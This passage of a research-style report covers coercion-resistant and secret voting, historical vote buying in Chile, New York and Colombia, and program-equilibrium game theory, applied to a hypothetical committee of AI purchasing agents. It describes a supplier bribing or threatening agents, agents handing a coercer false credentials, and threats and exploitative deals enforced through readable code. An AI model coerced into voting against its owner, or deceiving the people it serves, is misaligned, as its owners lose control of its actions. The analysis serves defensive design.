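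Küsters and colleagues also calculated the smallest δ that any system can achieve if it publishes the number of votes for each candidate. This minimum depends on the number of honest voters, the number of candidates and how likely people are to choose each one. The table applies their method to the contract vote, with one agent under pressure. The figures, including those for a vote that announces only the winner, are original to this report.

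| Chance that each other agent votes for the supplier | 5 agents, totals published | 5 agents, only the winner published | 101 agents, totals published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the other four agents are equally likely to vote either way, so the supplier's best test is whether it won. It wins 11 times in 16 if the agent obeys and 5 times in 16 if it doesn't, so δ is 6/16, or about 0.38. A bribe of about 27 would therefore offset a loss of 10, even though the ballot box leaks nothing.

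In the second row the other agents mostly favour the rival, so a single vote for the supplier is good evidence that the bribed agent obeyed. If the organisers announce only the winner, that evidence nearly disappears, because one vote would rarely change the outcome. A small committee that wants to prevent bribery should therefore consider keeping its totals secret. It would still need a way to prove that it named the right winner.

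What a low δ guarantees depends on the definition behind it, and researchers have found these definitions hard to write. In *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, Haines and Smyth (2019) examined formal definitions from four papers, including the one by Juels and colleagues, and judged all but one unsuitable. The remaining definition required burdensome calculations, so they proposed a simpler variant.

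### Using the ballot as a signature

A coercer can learn more from published results when voters can fill in a ballot in many different ways. If a ballot allows write-in candidates, a coercer can tell each voter to write in a particular string of random letters, then look for the strings in the results. Finding a string proves that the voter obeyed, and the vote is wasted because no real candidate has that name. For this reason, Juels and colleagues left write-in votes out of their model, and their scheme requires voters to prove that they chose a listed candidate.

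Rankings can serve the same purpose. Suppose voters rank ten candidates and the organisers publish every ranking without names. In an attack called pattern voting, a coercer demands first place for its favourite and gives each voter a different order for the other nine. There are 362,880 such orders, so nobody else is likely to use the same one by chance. In the contract vote, published comments would be enough, because the supplier could give each agent a different odd phrase to include.

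A voter can also stand out because everyone else behaves alike. Küsters and Müller show this with a variant of ThreeBallot, a paper system in which each voter fills in three slips. The voter marks the preferred candidate on two of them and the other candidate on one, and takes home a copy of one slip. Officials publish all the slips in random order. Each candidate gets one mark from every voter and a second from each supporter, so anyone can count a candidate's votes by subtracting the number of voters from that candidate's marks.

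In the variant, every honest voter marks both candidates on one slip, marks only their favourite on another, and leaves the third blank. Each takes home a copy of the slip with both marks, so the copies reveal nothing and privacy is as good as it can be. But a coercer who wants votes for B can order someone to bring home a slip with only B marked, mark both candidates on another, and leave the third blank. To vote for A and still bring home that slip, the voter has to mark A alone on both of the others, which leaves no blank slip. If five people vote and the officials publish only four blanks, the coercer knows that the voter disobeyed.

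So a change that gives honest voters more privacy can make coercion easier. In the contract vote, an agent that followed the supplier's unusual instructions would be easy to spot if the other four ran the same software and always filled in their ballots the same way.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) proved that Bingo Voting resists coercion as well as an ideal voting system would, while ThreeBallot falls well short even with few candidates.

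### Coercion at the last minute

Some systems let people vote again instead of giving them false credentials. In Estonia's online voting, a voter can replace a vote cast under pressure with a new one. This fails if the coercer stays with the voter, or keeps the voter's device, until voting closes.

Relatives are well placed to coerce voters. In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Boston about voter coercion, including vote buying. Thirty-nine said that they or someone they knew had experienced it. They named family members as the source more often than anyone else, and several described people who watched their spouses vote and told them what to choose.

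Loki, which Giustolisi and colleagues proposed in 2024, was meant to protect voters who are alone only once, at any time before voting closes. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, to which a trusted server adds decoys. The voter includes with every ballot an encrypted list of the earlier ballots they cast freely. A coerced voter gives a wrong list, and the server ignores the coerced ballot and adds a fresh copy of the last free one. The list works like a password that builds up during the election, so nobody has to issue one beforehand.

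Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer could often guess a voter's list. A record of two ballots allows only four possible lists, and most records would be short because few people vote more than once. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95% of online voters voted only once. Using those figures, they calculated that a coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed in at least 80% of cases, and one with time for a single ballot in about 27%. After a correct guess, the server's list no longer matches the voter's, so the voter can't easily undo the damage.

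They also found that Loki couldn't protect a voter whom a coercer had ordered not to vote. The server adds at least one decoy ballot to every record. If a record contains only one ballot, apart from the copies that the server makes automatically, that ballot must be the decoy, so the coercer knows that the voter obeyed.

Their more general result is that no small repair would have saved the design. Suppose a voter and the organisers share no secret when voting begins, so that the coercer can learn everything the voter knows. There are two possibilities:

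- If it is easy to replace an earlier ballot, the coercer waits until the voter has voted and replaces theirs.
- If it is hard, the coercer votes first, and the voter can't replace the coercer's ballot.

The theorem covers systems that count a voter's last valid ballot and meet some technical conditions. Qiao and colleagues believe every known coercion-resistant design meets these conditions. If the supplier took over an agent's connection just before the contract vote closed, the organisers could not tell the agent's ballot from the supplier's unless they had given the agent a secret beforehand.

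Qiao and colleagues repaired Loki by giving each voter a random credential at registration, much as Juels and colleagues had done. In their version, the server also adds a ballot to every record at regular intervals, whether or not the voter has voted, so a short record no longer reveals an abstention. This version requires more trust in the server, which sees the credentials and must issue them honestly.

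A secret agreed in advance is useful only while the coercer can't find it. This is a particular problem for AI agents, because anyone who controls the computer an agent runs on may be able to copy all its secrets. David Chaum and colleagues designed a voting system for the extreme case in which the coercer learns all the voter's secrets. It relies on helpers, called hedgehogs, and assumes that the coercer can't observe the voter's dealings with them. An AI agent's owner might be able to serve as its helper. Chaum and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful coercer can always stop someone from voting.

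### Can people use false credentials?

In any system that uses false credentials, honest voters need to know that their own credential is real, because a dishonest registrar could give everyone false ones and keep the real ones. But if the registrar gives a voter an ordinary proof that a credential is real, the voter can show that proof to a coercer.

TRIP, a registration system that Merino and colleagues tested in their Boston study, solves this through the order of its steps. The voter goes alone into a booth with a machine and a stack of envelopes, each printed with a code. For a real credential, the machine first prints part of a zero-knowledge proof. The voter then picks an envelope and scans its code, and the machine prints an answer that depends on the code. Because the machine had to print the first part before it received the code, it couldn't have prepared a false proof.

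For a false credential, the voter scans the envelope first. The machine then has the code before it prints anything, so it can produce a false proof that passes every mathematical check. The two finished papers look equally valid. Only the voter knows whether the printing or the scan came first for each one, and marks the envelopes to remember which credential is real. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) reports formal proofs that the system combines verifiability with coercion resistance.

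In the Boston study, 120 people used the version with false credentials, and 30 used one without. They watched a short video, registered at a table in a park, and cast a mock vote. Of the 120, 96% understood what false credentials were for, and 53% said they would create some in a real election. But 10% voted with a false credential by mistake, and in a real election the talliers would have dropped their votes without telling them. Of all 150 participants, 83% created their credentials without help and used them correctly.

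The participants gave the system an average of 70.4 out of 100 for ease of use, slightly above the industry average of 68. On a trust scale from −3 to 3, those who had seen false credentials gave it an average of 1.25, compared with 1.38 for hand-marked paper ballots at a polling station.

These results are encouraging for such an unfamiliar idea, but the test was easier than real life. The participants voted a few minutes after registering, when they could still remember which credential was which, and nobody was threatening them or trying to catch them lying. An error rate of 10% would also be too high for a small committee. If each of the five agents independently made this mistake 10% of the time, at least one vote would be lost in 41% of contract votes.

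Software should be better than people at keeping the real and false credentials apart, but lying may be harder for an AI agent. The scheme works only if the agent gives the supplier a false credential and insists that it is real. A model trained to be honest might refuse, or might give itself away when questioned. One solution would be to keep the real credential in a separate, simpler program that casts the vote, and to give the agent a credential without telling it whether it is real. The agent could then hand it over without lying, and the supplier couldn't find out whether it was real by questioning the agent.

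## Did the secret ballot stop vote buying and intimidation?

Governments have tested strong secrecy on people since 1856, when Australia first used government-printed ballot papers that listed every option. Before countries adopted such papers, their ballots were often secret only in name. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) gives examples from Europe. German parties printed their own ballots, and a poor man often couldn't get one for anybody but the squire's candidate. In France before 1913, officials could often tell how people had voted from the thickness, colour or size of the paper. They told local notables, who were often the voters' landlords or employers.

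### Landowners and their workers in Chile

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, and Baland and Robinson used the reform to measure how much landowners had controlled their workers' votes. Many large farms employed inquilinos, permanent workers who lived on the estate, often for generations.

Landowners couldn't watch their workers all day, so they gave them a reason to work hard by paying more than they could earn elsewhere. Workers therefore feared dismissal, and a landowner who could see their ballots could, at little extra cost, threaten to dismiss them over a vote as well as over bad work. In Baland and Robinson's model, this makes it cheaper for a party to buy votes from landowners than from the workers themselves.

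If that is how it worked, the right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, should have lost most after 1958 where inquilinos were common. Baland and Robinson compared 246 municipalities in the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965:

| Inquilinos per registered voter | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
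| Above the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |

The right lost ground everywhere, so secrecy can't explain the whole fall. But the right lost 14.1 points more in municipalities with many inquilinos than elsewhere, which almost closed the gap between the two groups. A more detailed analysis found a similar result. Before the reform, municipalities with more inquilinos gave the right a larger share of the vote, and this relationship was about as strong in 1949 and 1953 as in 1957. By 1965 it had disappeared. A slow drift in rural politics would not produce that pattern.

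Baland and Robinson had no record of how many inquilinos voted, which is the weak point in their evidence. The electorate grew between the two elections, so they had to assume how many of the new voters were inquilinos. Most of their assumptions lead to the same conclusion. But if the number of inquilinos who voted stayed constant while the electorate grew, the estimated change in their behaviour is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baland and Robinson consider that assumption the least plausible.

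Land prices support their account. Their follow-up, *The Political Value of Land* (2012), as quoted by Bellemare in *Land and Politics*, found that the reform lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where inquilinos were common. Buyers had apparently been paying for the votes that came with an estate as well as for the land.

Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. *From Open to Secret Ballot*, a study of reforms in Western Europe and the US states, argues that rising incomes, urbanisation and education undermined vote markets, which led to the switch to secrecy. If so, some of the decline in vote buying would have happened without the secret ballot. This is less of a problem for the Chilean comparison, because every municipality changed its ballot at the same time.

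Even in Chile, the reform protected only the vote. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still threaten to dismiss workers for visible actions, such as joining a union or a demonstration.

### Paying people to stay home

In New York, vote buyers seem to have switched to paying people not to vote, which they could still observe. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) investigated why turnout in the northern United States fell around 1900. They examined New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically studied election stories in newspapers of the time. According to Guenther's summary, stories from around the time of the reform described less vote buying and more payments to politically unaligned voters to stay home.

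Newspaper stories are a rough measure because they depend on what reporters heard and chose to print. Turnout figures are ambiguous too. Morton and Ou, in *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, note that most researchers attribute the fall in American turnout to a decline in vote buying, but that Kousser earlier blamed the new ballot. Voters had to be able to read it, which kept many black and poor people from voting.

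Someone who pays people to stay home can check that they did so from the list of who voted, without seeing any ballots. Juels and colleagues warned about coercers who order voters to abstain, and this buyer uses money instead of threats. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models when a buyer would do this. If the buyer can see votes, paying for abstention is possible but never the best plan. Under a secret ballot, the best plan is to pay lukewarm supporters to turn out and lukewarm opponents to stay home. More people then act against their own preferences than under open voting, and the election may even be cheaper to buy.

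An example original to this report shows why secrecy can increase the number of bribes. Suppose that without bribes, everyone in a town of 100 would vote, 55 for the rival and 45 for the buyer's candidate. The only buyer knows which side each person is on. Nobody expects their own vote to decide the election, so people want compensation only for acting against their own preference. Each of the rival's supporters asks for 15 to switch sides or 10 to stay home.

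- If votes are visible, the buyer pays six opponents to switch and wins by 51 to 49, at a cost of 90.
- If votes are secret, the buyer pays eleven opponents to stay home and wins by 45 to 44, at a cost of 110.

A switched vote changes the margin by two and an abstention changes it by one, so a buyer who pays for abstentions because votes are secret has to bribe nearly twice as many people. A buyer who can see votes would rather pay 15 for one switch than 20 for two abstentions, which change the margin by the same amount. Lukewarm voters are the natural targets because they ask for the least. The buyer can also add one to the margin by paying a supporter who wouldn't otherwise vote to turn out, which probably costs less.

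Secrecy makes this election more expensive to buy, and under these assumptions it could never make an election cheaper to buy. A buyer who can see votes can also pay people to stay home, so secrecy only removes options. Secrecy could therefore produce the kind of saving Morgan and Vardy describe only if it changed something else, such as how people vote when nobody pays them or how much money they ask for.

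*On the buyability of voting bodies* finds that secrecy is an effective defence when interest groups bid against each other for votes, but much less effective against a single buyer. Only one supplier offers bribes in the contract vote, so secrecy is less effective there.

### Paying by the polling station

Buyers can also pay groups instead of individuals. *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda 2017) studied brokers, the local middlemen who buy votes for a candidate. Brokers can't see individual votes in a secret ballot, but in Colombia they can see the published totals for each polling station and make future payments depend on them. Rueda found more vote buying where polling stations were smaller, using survey data and reports from election monitors and citizens. The evidence suggested that brokers used the totals to enforce the deals, rather than just getting better at working out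 who had obeyed.

Group payments become less effective as the group grows, because each person's vote matters less. The distinguishing gap from the bribery formula shows by how much, in a calculation original to this report. Suppose obeying costs a voter 10, each of the others obeys with a probability of 95%, and the broker pays everyone at the station if the candidate's total reaches a target. A voter's own ballot affects the payment only if the others leave the total exactly one vote short. The figures assume that the broker picks the target that makes this most likely:

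| Voters at the station | Chance that one ballot decides the payment (δ) | Smallest payment per voter that works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 12 |
| 50 | 26% | 38 |
| 400 | 9% | 110 |

Colombia's rules make it possible to test the effect of station size. According to Rueda and Ruiz, in *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption*, most polling stations there are limited to 400 registered voters, and officials open another when a precinct exceeds the limit. A precinct with 800 voters has two stations of 400, and one more voter would bring it to three stations averaging 267. Municipalities just above and just below a multiple of 400 should otherwise be alike, so Rueda and Ruiz compared them to estimate how vote buying affects government. They found that 10% more reports of vote buying made a mayor 4.8 percentage points more likely to be prosecuted for misconduct and 2.6 points more likely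 to lose office for it. The mayors' offences were mostly embezzlement and breaches of contracting law, and seldom concerned the election.

Parties use the same totals to check on their brokers, who may keep the money and do nothing. Political Science Now's *How Turnout Buying Depends Upon the Party's Capacity to Monitor Brokers* describes a study of Mexico, where precincts with more polling stations publish more detailed results. The extra detail raised turnout and the vote for two of the main parties.

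Some Brazilian politicians bought votes by bringing in people from nearby districts to register and vote, as Hidalgo (2016) describes in *Voter Buying*. Official audits of the voter rolls made this harder and reduced the electorate by 12 percentage points.

A gift can also make voters doubt that the ballot is secret, because a politician who hands out gifts may seem to have some way of checking how people vote. Ascencio and Chang, in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue from a survey experiment in Mexico that the offer itself creates this doubt. *Combating Vote Selling*, a study of Philippine campaigns against the practice, reports that Cardinal Sin, the Archbishop of Manila, told voters to "take the bait but not the hook", meaning that they should accept the money and vote as they liked. His advice works only for voters who trust the secrecy of the ballot.

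### Buying around decoy ballots

*Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* proposes giving some people real ballots and others decoys, which look the same but don't count. Only the holder knows which kind a ballot is. People with decoys can sell them, and a buyer who can't tell them from real ballots wastes most of the money.

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2017), in *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots*, found a way for the buyer to make people reveal which kind they have. They call it the Devil's Menu. Suppose there are ten districts, each with 10 real ballots and 90 decoys. A real ballot is worth 10 to its holder and a decoy is worth nothing. The buyer wants all the real ballots in any two districts, and asks everyone to apply for one of two price lists:

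| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| District chosen | 10.01 | 2.02 |
| District not chosen | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The buyer promises to choose the two districts with the fewest applications for list 1 per real ballot, and to break ties at random. Once people know their price, they can sell or refuse.

People with real ballots apply for list 1, because no other price exceeds 10. If only they have applied for it, every district is tied, and a decoy holder who also applies, hoping for 10.01, rules out their own district and gets 0.01. Applying for list 2 instead gives the decoy holder a one-in-five chance of 2.02 and otherwise 0.02, an average of 0.42.

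The decoy holders also can't do better by all applying for list 1. Each would have a one-in-five chance of 10.01, worth 2.01 on average including the consolation price. Any one of them could move to list 2, which would make their own district the least crowded, and receive 2.02 for certain. Gersbach and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium, in which real ballots go to list 1 and decoys to list 2.

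Buying every ballot in two districts at 10.01 each would cost about 2,002, but with the menu the buyer pays about 578. The decoys still raise the buyer's cost, since the 20 real ballots alone would have cost only 200. But Gersbach and colleagues also give versions that reduce the price of a decoy almost to zero.

The scheme makes the strong assumptions that everyone knows how many real ballots each district has, understands the incentives, and believes the buyer will follow the rules exactly. It also wouldn't carry over directly to the false credentials of Juels and colleagues, because an agent with a real credential can make up a false one and sell that, so applying for list 1 would prove nothing.

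### Hiding donations from politicians

Secrecy can protect politicians as well as voters. Mayer's *Answering Ayres* describes a 1998 proposal by Ian Ayres and Jeremy Bulow to keep politicians from knowing who funded their campaigns, or at least how much each donor gave. A politician who can't check a donor's claims about a contribution has little reason to do favours in return.

*The Secret Refund Booth* (Ackerman and Ayres, 2006) describes how such a "donation booth" would work. Donors pay into a blind trust, and a public agency tells each candidate the total but not who gave large sums. In a milder version, the agency publishes every gift but lets donors secretly take back some or all of their money within five days. The public record then shows only the maximum each donor could have given.

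Chile adopted a version of the booth in 2003. Someone making a medium-sized donation (more than about $680) paid the money into an election commission account at a bank and received two slips. One showed the donor's name and the amount, for tax purposes, and the other showed only the amount. The donor took the second slip to the commission's office, wrote the candidate's name on it in a curtained booth, and dropped it into a box, so neither slip connected the donor to the candidate.

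Donors had to disclose the largest gifts but could avoid this by splitting them into medium-sized ones, so they could choose secrecy or publicity. Ackerman and Ayres consider this choice a serious weakness, for the same reason that optional secrecy fails in voting. Even so, donors made 86% of contributions above the threshold anonymously in the 2004 municipal elections, according to Salvador Valdés-Prieto, the economist who designed the scheme.

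Chileans used the donation booth, but their use of it doesn't show that it hid donors' identities from politicians. Sunlight Foundation's *Snap Shot Chile* (2014) reported suspicions that most candidates knew who their donors were, because the donations were so few and so large. If a donor promises a large sum and the account grows by that amount the next day, the candidate can probably infer who gave it. In *Fortalecer el financiamiento ciudadano de la política*, using data the electoral service supplied in 2007, Valdés-Prieto wrote that progress with presidential candidates had not extended to parliamentary candidates, who received too few contributions each week. He proposed holding back a candidate's money until enough contributions had arrived, then releasing an advance of random size.

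New scandals over illegal political funding, known as Penta and SQM, led Chile to reform its rules in 2016, according to International IDEA's *Political Finance in the Digital Age in Chile* (2024). The reform abolished the secret contributions and banned donations from companies and other organisations (Fundación Jaime Guzmán, 2018). The Penta case involved allegations of illegal payments, which suggests that donors who want influence can bypass a secret donation system. It doesn't show that the system failed to keep donations secret.

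### The case for public votes

Chile's donation booth also kept voters from learning who paid for campaigns. *Financing of elections*, a Chilean legal study, argues that this secrecy damaged trust in institutions. Philosophers have made a similar objection to the secret ballot itself.

Brennan and Pettit (1990) argue in *Unveiling the Vote* that secrecy works poorly whether a vote should express the voter's overall preference, private interests included, or the voter's judgement of what is best for everyone. A single vote almost never changes the result of a large election, so even a selfish voter has little reason to vote carefully. Public voting adds a reason, because people care what others think of them and will want to cast a vote they can defend. John Stuart Mill held a similar view and compared the voter's duty to a juror's.

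Brennan and Pettit accept that bribery, intimidation and blackmail weaken their case for public voting, but think many modern societies could prevent these without secrecy. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well a society can protect people whose votes everyone can see, a protection the Chilean inquilinos did not have.

Morton and Ou tested the claim that public voting makes people less selfish. They divided ten students into a group of six and a group of four, and all ten voted for one of two parties. In one kind of election, each member of the majority earned $25 if party A won and $20 if party B won, while each member of the minority earned $5 if A won and $20 if B won. A majority voter who chose B was therefore voting to give up $5 so that each member of the minority could gain $15. In some sessions the students voted secretly, and in others they showed their votes to the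 rest of the group.

Morton and Ou found that public voting gave the unselfish option an advantage of 27%. When given the choice, a substantial minority of the people who stood to lose from public voting still chose it. The result is good evidence that being watched changes votes. But Morton and Ou deliberately left out any outsider who could bribe or threaten the voters, and being watched by an employer is very different from being watched by neighbours who value fairness.

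### Which methods would work on AI agents?

Several of these methods would probably be cheaper to use on software than on people. The comparison is original to this report.

Group payments work poorly on 400 people because each person can disobey and hope that the others deliver the total. But 400 copies of the same program, given the same information, may all make the same choice. If they do, and each copy takes this into account, the distinguishing gap returns to nearly 1 and the smallest payment that works falls from 110 to about 10. Small committees are vulnerable even when their members differ, as the figures for a station of five show. To make group payments harder to use, organisers can combine the totals of several votes or publish only the winner.

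Importing voters would also be cheaper, because copying a program costs far less than taking people to another town. The defence is to give each verified owner one vote, however many agents they have.

The Devil's Menu would be hard to explain to a crowd, and few people would trust a criminal to follow its rules. But software agents could work out the incentives themselves, and a blockchain contract like the one Buterin proposed could bind the buyer to the rules. Agents might also organise against the scheme more easily than people could, for example by all agreeing not to apply.

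If an AI agent or its owner depends on another company for something hard to replace, such as computing power or a key component, that company could threaten to cut off the supply, much as a landowner could threaten to dismiss a worker. The threat would be just as easy to make, and the company could use it to influence any action it can see.

Paid abstention should be easier to prevent. The organisers of the contract vote can require every agent to submit an encrypted ballot that includes "abstain" as a choice. The supplier then can't tell who abstained, as long as the organisers don't publish how many did. An agent could still show the supplier that it hadn't voted by submitting nothing, but the organisers would also see that its ballot was missing and could ask its owner for it before counting the votes.

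## What can agents enforce when they can read each other's code?

Landowners and vote buyers needed evidence of what people had already done, but two AI agents that can read each other's programs may not need it. For example, without receipts, each of the two purchasing agents that promised to swap votes on steel and paint does better by breaking its promise. That can change if each can read the other's program before the vote.

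Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this can rescue the deal. He started from an observation he credited to John von Neumann, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose both owners submit this program:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The programs match, so both agents keep their promises and get 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other agent defects, and the owner who switched gets 0 at best. Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Neither program checks how the other voted, so the agents enforce their swap without a receipt.

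Each side needs to know that the program it reads is the one that will cast the vote. In Tennenholtz's model, one computer runs both programs. Agents on separate machines could use remote attestation to check this.

### Cooperating without identical code

Cooperation is fragile when it depends on the programs being exact copies. Adding a comment to one program is enough to prevent it, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In episode 49 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gave the example of one owner who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the text differs, so both agents defect.

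Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

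Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, provided they can search through long enough proofs. This result is harder to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to defect.

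The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P. Here P is the statement "both programs will cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can show that a proof of P would make P true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

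This looks like a circular argument, but Critch and colleagues outline why it is valid:

1. Write a sentence, S, that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs will cooperate." A standard theorem in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can then verify that S has a proof, and combine this with what S states to prove that both programs will cooperate.
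3. The programs cooperate whenever they can find such a proof. So if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so this reasoning has just proved S.
4. Now that S has a proof, it follows from S that both programs will cooperate.

At no point does the argument assume that the programs cooperate. It assumes only that they would act on a proof.

The result depends on which kind of proof the programs look for. A program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect seems friendlier than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a rule like FairBot's.

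FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that defects in this case and gets the 3. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but an agent that keeps its promises unconditionally would lose out to it.

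### Running the other program instead

An AI agent built on a large neural network may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it, but another program can still run it and check what it does. The obvious rule, to run the other program and copy its choice, fails if both programs follow it, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program sometimes cooperate without running the other program. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two copies play each other, each program in the chain of simulations, including the first, has a one-in-ten chance of ending it, so a chain contains nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the program that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. A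 program that always defects against this one gets 3 in one case out of ten and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.3, so its owner would do better to cooperate and get 2.

Owners who write their programs separately may choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other, while the copy-matching program defects against both.

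With three or more agents, each program has to run at least two others, which each run two more, and the simulations can multiply faster than the 10% rule stops them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by having each program use a list of random numbers to decide in advance how many rounds to simulate. Each program runs the others with the start of the list removed, so a simulated program always has fewer rounds left than the one running it, and the simulations must end.

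### Enforcing unfair deals

Programs that can read each other can enforce much more than fair cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff down. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the vote swap, each agent's minimum is 0, because it can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, and the other agent can hold it to 0 by defecting too.

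The theorem therefore also covers exploitation. In the following example, whose numbers are original to this report, both owners submit a program with these rules:

- If the other program is identical, the steel agent defects with probability 0.6 and the paint agent always cooperates.
- Otherwise, defect.

The average payoffs are:

- steel agent: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6
- paint agent: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2

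If either owner submits a different program, the other agent defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 0. The paint agent's owner is better off with 0.2, so neither owner gains by switching. This exploitation wastes value, since the two payoffs add up to 2.8 instead of the 4 that full cooperation would bring. The steel agent could even defect two times in three, which would leave the paint agent with exactly 0.

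A deal like this is easier to enforce with readable code than with receipts. A receipt for one vote shows only whether the steel agent defected that time, but the agent's code shows that it defects with probability 0.6 and no more.

Visible commitments can also harm people who are not party to them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price, and cites research showing that these promises can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. A seller that cut its price would win no customers, because its competitors would have to match the cut at once.

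Simulating programs cannot always enforce as much as copy-matching ones. Cooper and colleagues show that simulating programs can enforce almost everything the folk theorem allows if they all use the same random numbers, but not if each has its own. In their example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all share fairly, and one who grabs more can get 14. The other two can hold him to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. If the pirates' programs have separate random numbers, a pirate who grabs three-quarters of the time averages more than 10, whatever the other two do. When the other two's programs simulate him, they sometimes see him sharing when he is grabbing, and they don't always see the same thing, so the two pirates can't reliably punish him together.

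### Why it matters who commits first

A program can contain a threat as easily as a promise. Suppose, in an example original to this report, that the supplier with the worse product also uses an AI agent, which can read the voting agent's program and so needs no receipt. The supplier threatens to cut off deliveries of another part if the voting agent votes for the rival. If the voting agent obeys, its owner loses 10 and the supplier gains 20. If the supplier cuts off deliveries, the owner loses 30 and the supplier loses 15.

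If the supplier could still back down after a refusal, it would, so the agent could safely refuse. But the supplier can submit a program that cuts off deliveries automatically, and let the agent read it. The payoffs then depend on the two programs (the supplier's comes first in each cell):

| | Agent's program gives in to threats | Agent's program ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's program threatens | 20, −10 | −15, −30 |
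| Supplier's program doesn't threaten | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the agent reads the threat before its owner has fixed its program, the owner's best choice is to give in and lose 10 instead of 30. If the supplier first reads a program that ignores threats, its best choice is not to threaten. Both results are program equilibria, and the side that commits first gets the one it prefers. But if the supplier commits to its threat at the same moment as the agent commits to ignoring it, the supplier gets −15 and the agent gets −30, the worst result for each.

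Because going first is an advantage, both sides have a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before they know much about each other. Conditional commitments made separately may also be incompatible. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday, where one will go if and only if the other goes, and the other will go if and only if the first stays at home. No pair of choices satisfies both rules. In their basic model, players whose rules conflict in this way get the worst payoff in the game.

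Going first can also lead to a fair deal. In the podcast, Oesterheld pointed out that the rule "run the other program and copy it" works if one owner submits it before the other has chosen a program. The paint agent's owner could escape the exploitative deal by submitting this rule first. After reading it, the steel agent's owner will earn 2 by submitting a program that always cooperates, and less by submitting one that defects more often.

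### Refusing to respond to threats

A supplier has no reason to threaten an agent that ignores threats, as long as the supplier reads the agent's program before deciding whether to threaten it. Governments try something similar when they announce that they don't negotiate with terrorists, a policy that Oesterheld compared to a line in a country's source code.

Some suppliers may threaten an agent even if its program ignores threats, because they committed earlier, cannot read the program or don't believe it. Suppose a fraction s of suppliers threaten whatever the program says, and the rest threaten only agents that give in. An agent that gives in is threatened by every supplier and loses 10 each time. An agent that ignores threats loses 30 to a fraction s of suppliers and nothing to the others, an average of 30 × s. Refusing is therefore better if fewer than one supplier in three threatens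 regardless. These numbers are again original to this report.

An agent that refuses threats also has to recognise them. The rule "otherwise, defect" in the copy-matching program is a kind of threat, and an agent that ignored it would lose the vote swap. One possible test is whether the other side would want to carry out the act even if it weren't making a threat. An agent with no deal has good reason to defect, but the supplier would lose money by cutting off deliveries and would do so only to back up its threat. To apply this test, an agent has to know the other side's interests, and a supplier could pretend that it had wanted to end the deliveries all along.

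### Making threats less harmful

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a way to reduce the damage from threats without refusing them. An owner gives its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the owner really cares about. For example, if the supplier threatens to burn 15 of its own money, the agent could respond exactly as it would to a threat to cut off deliveries.

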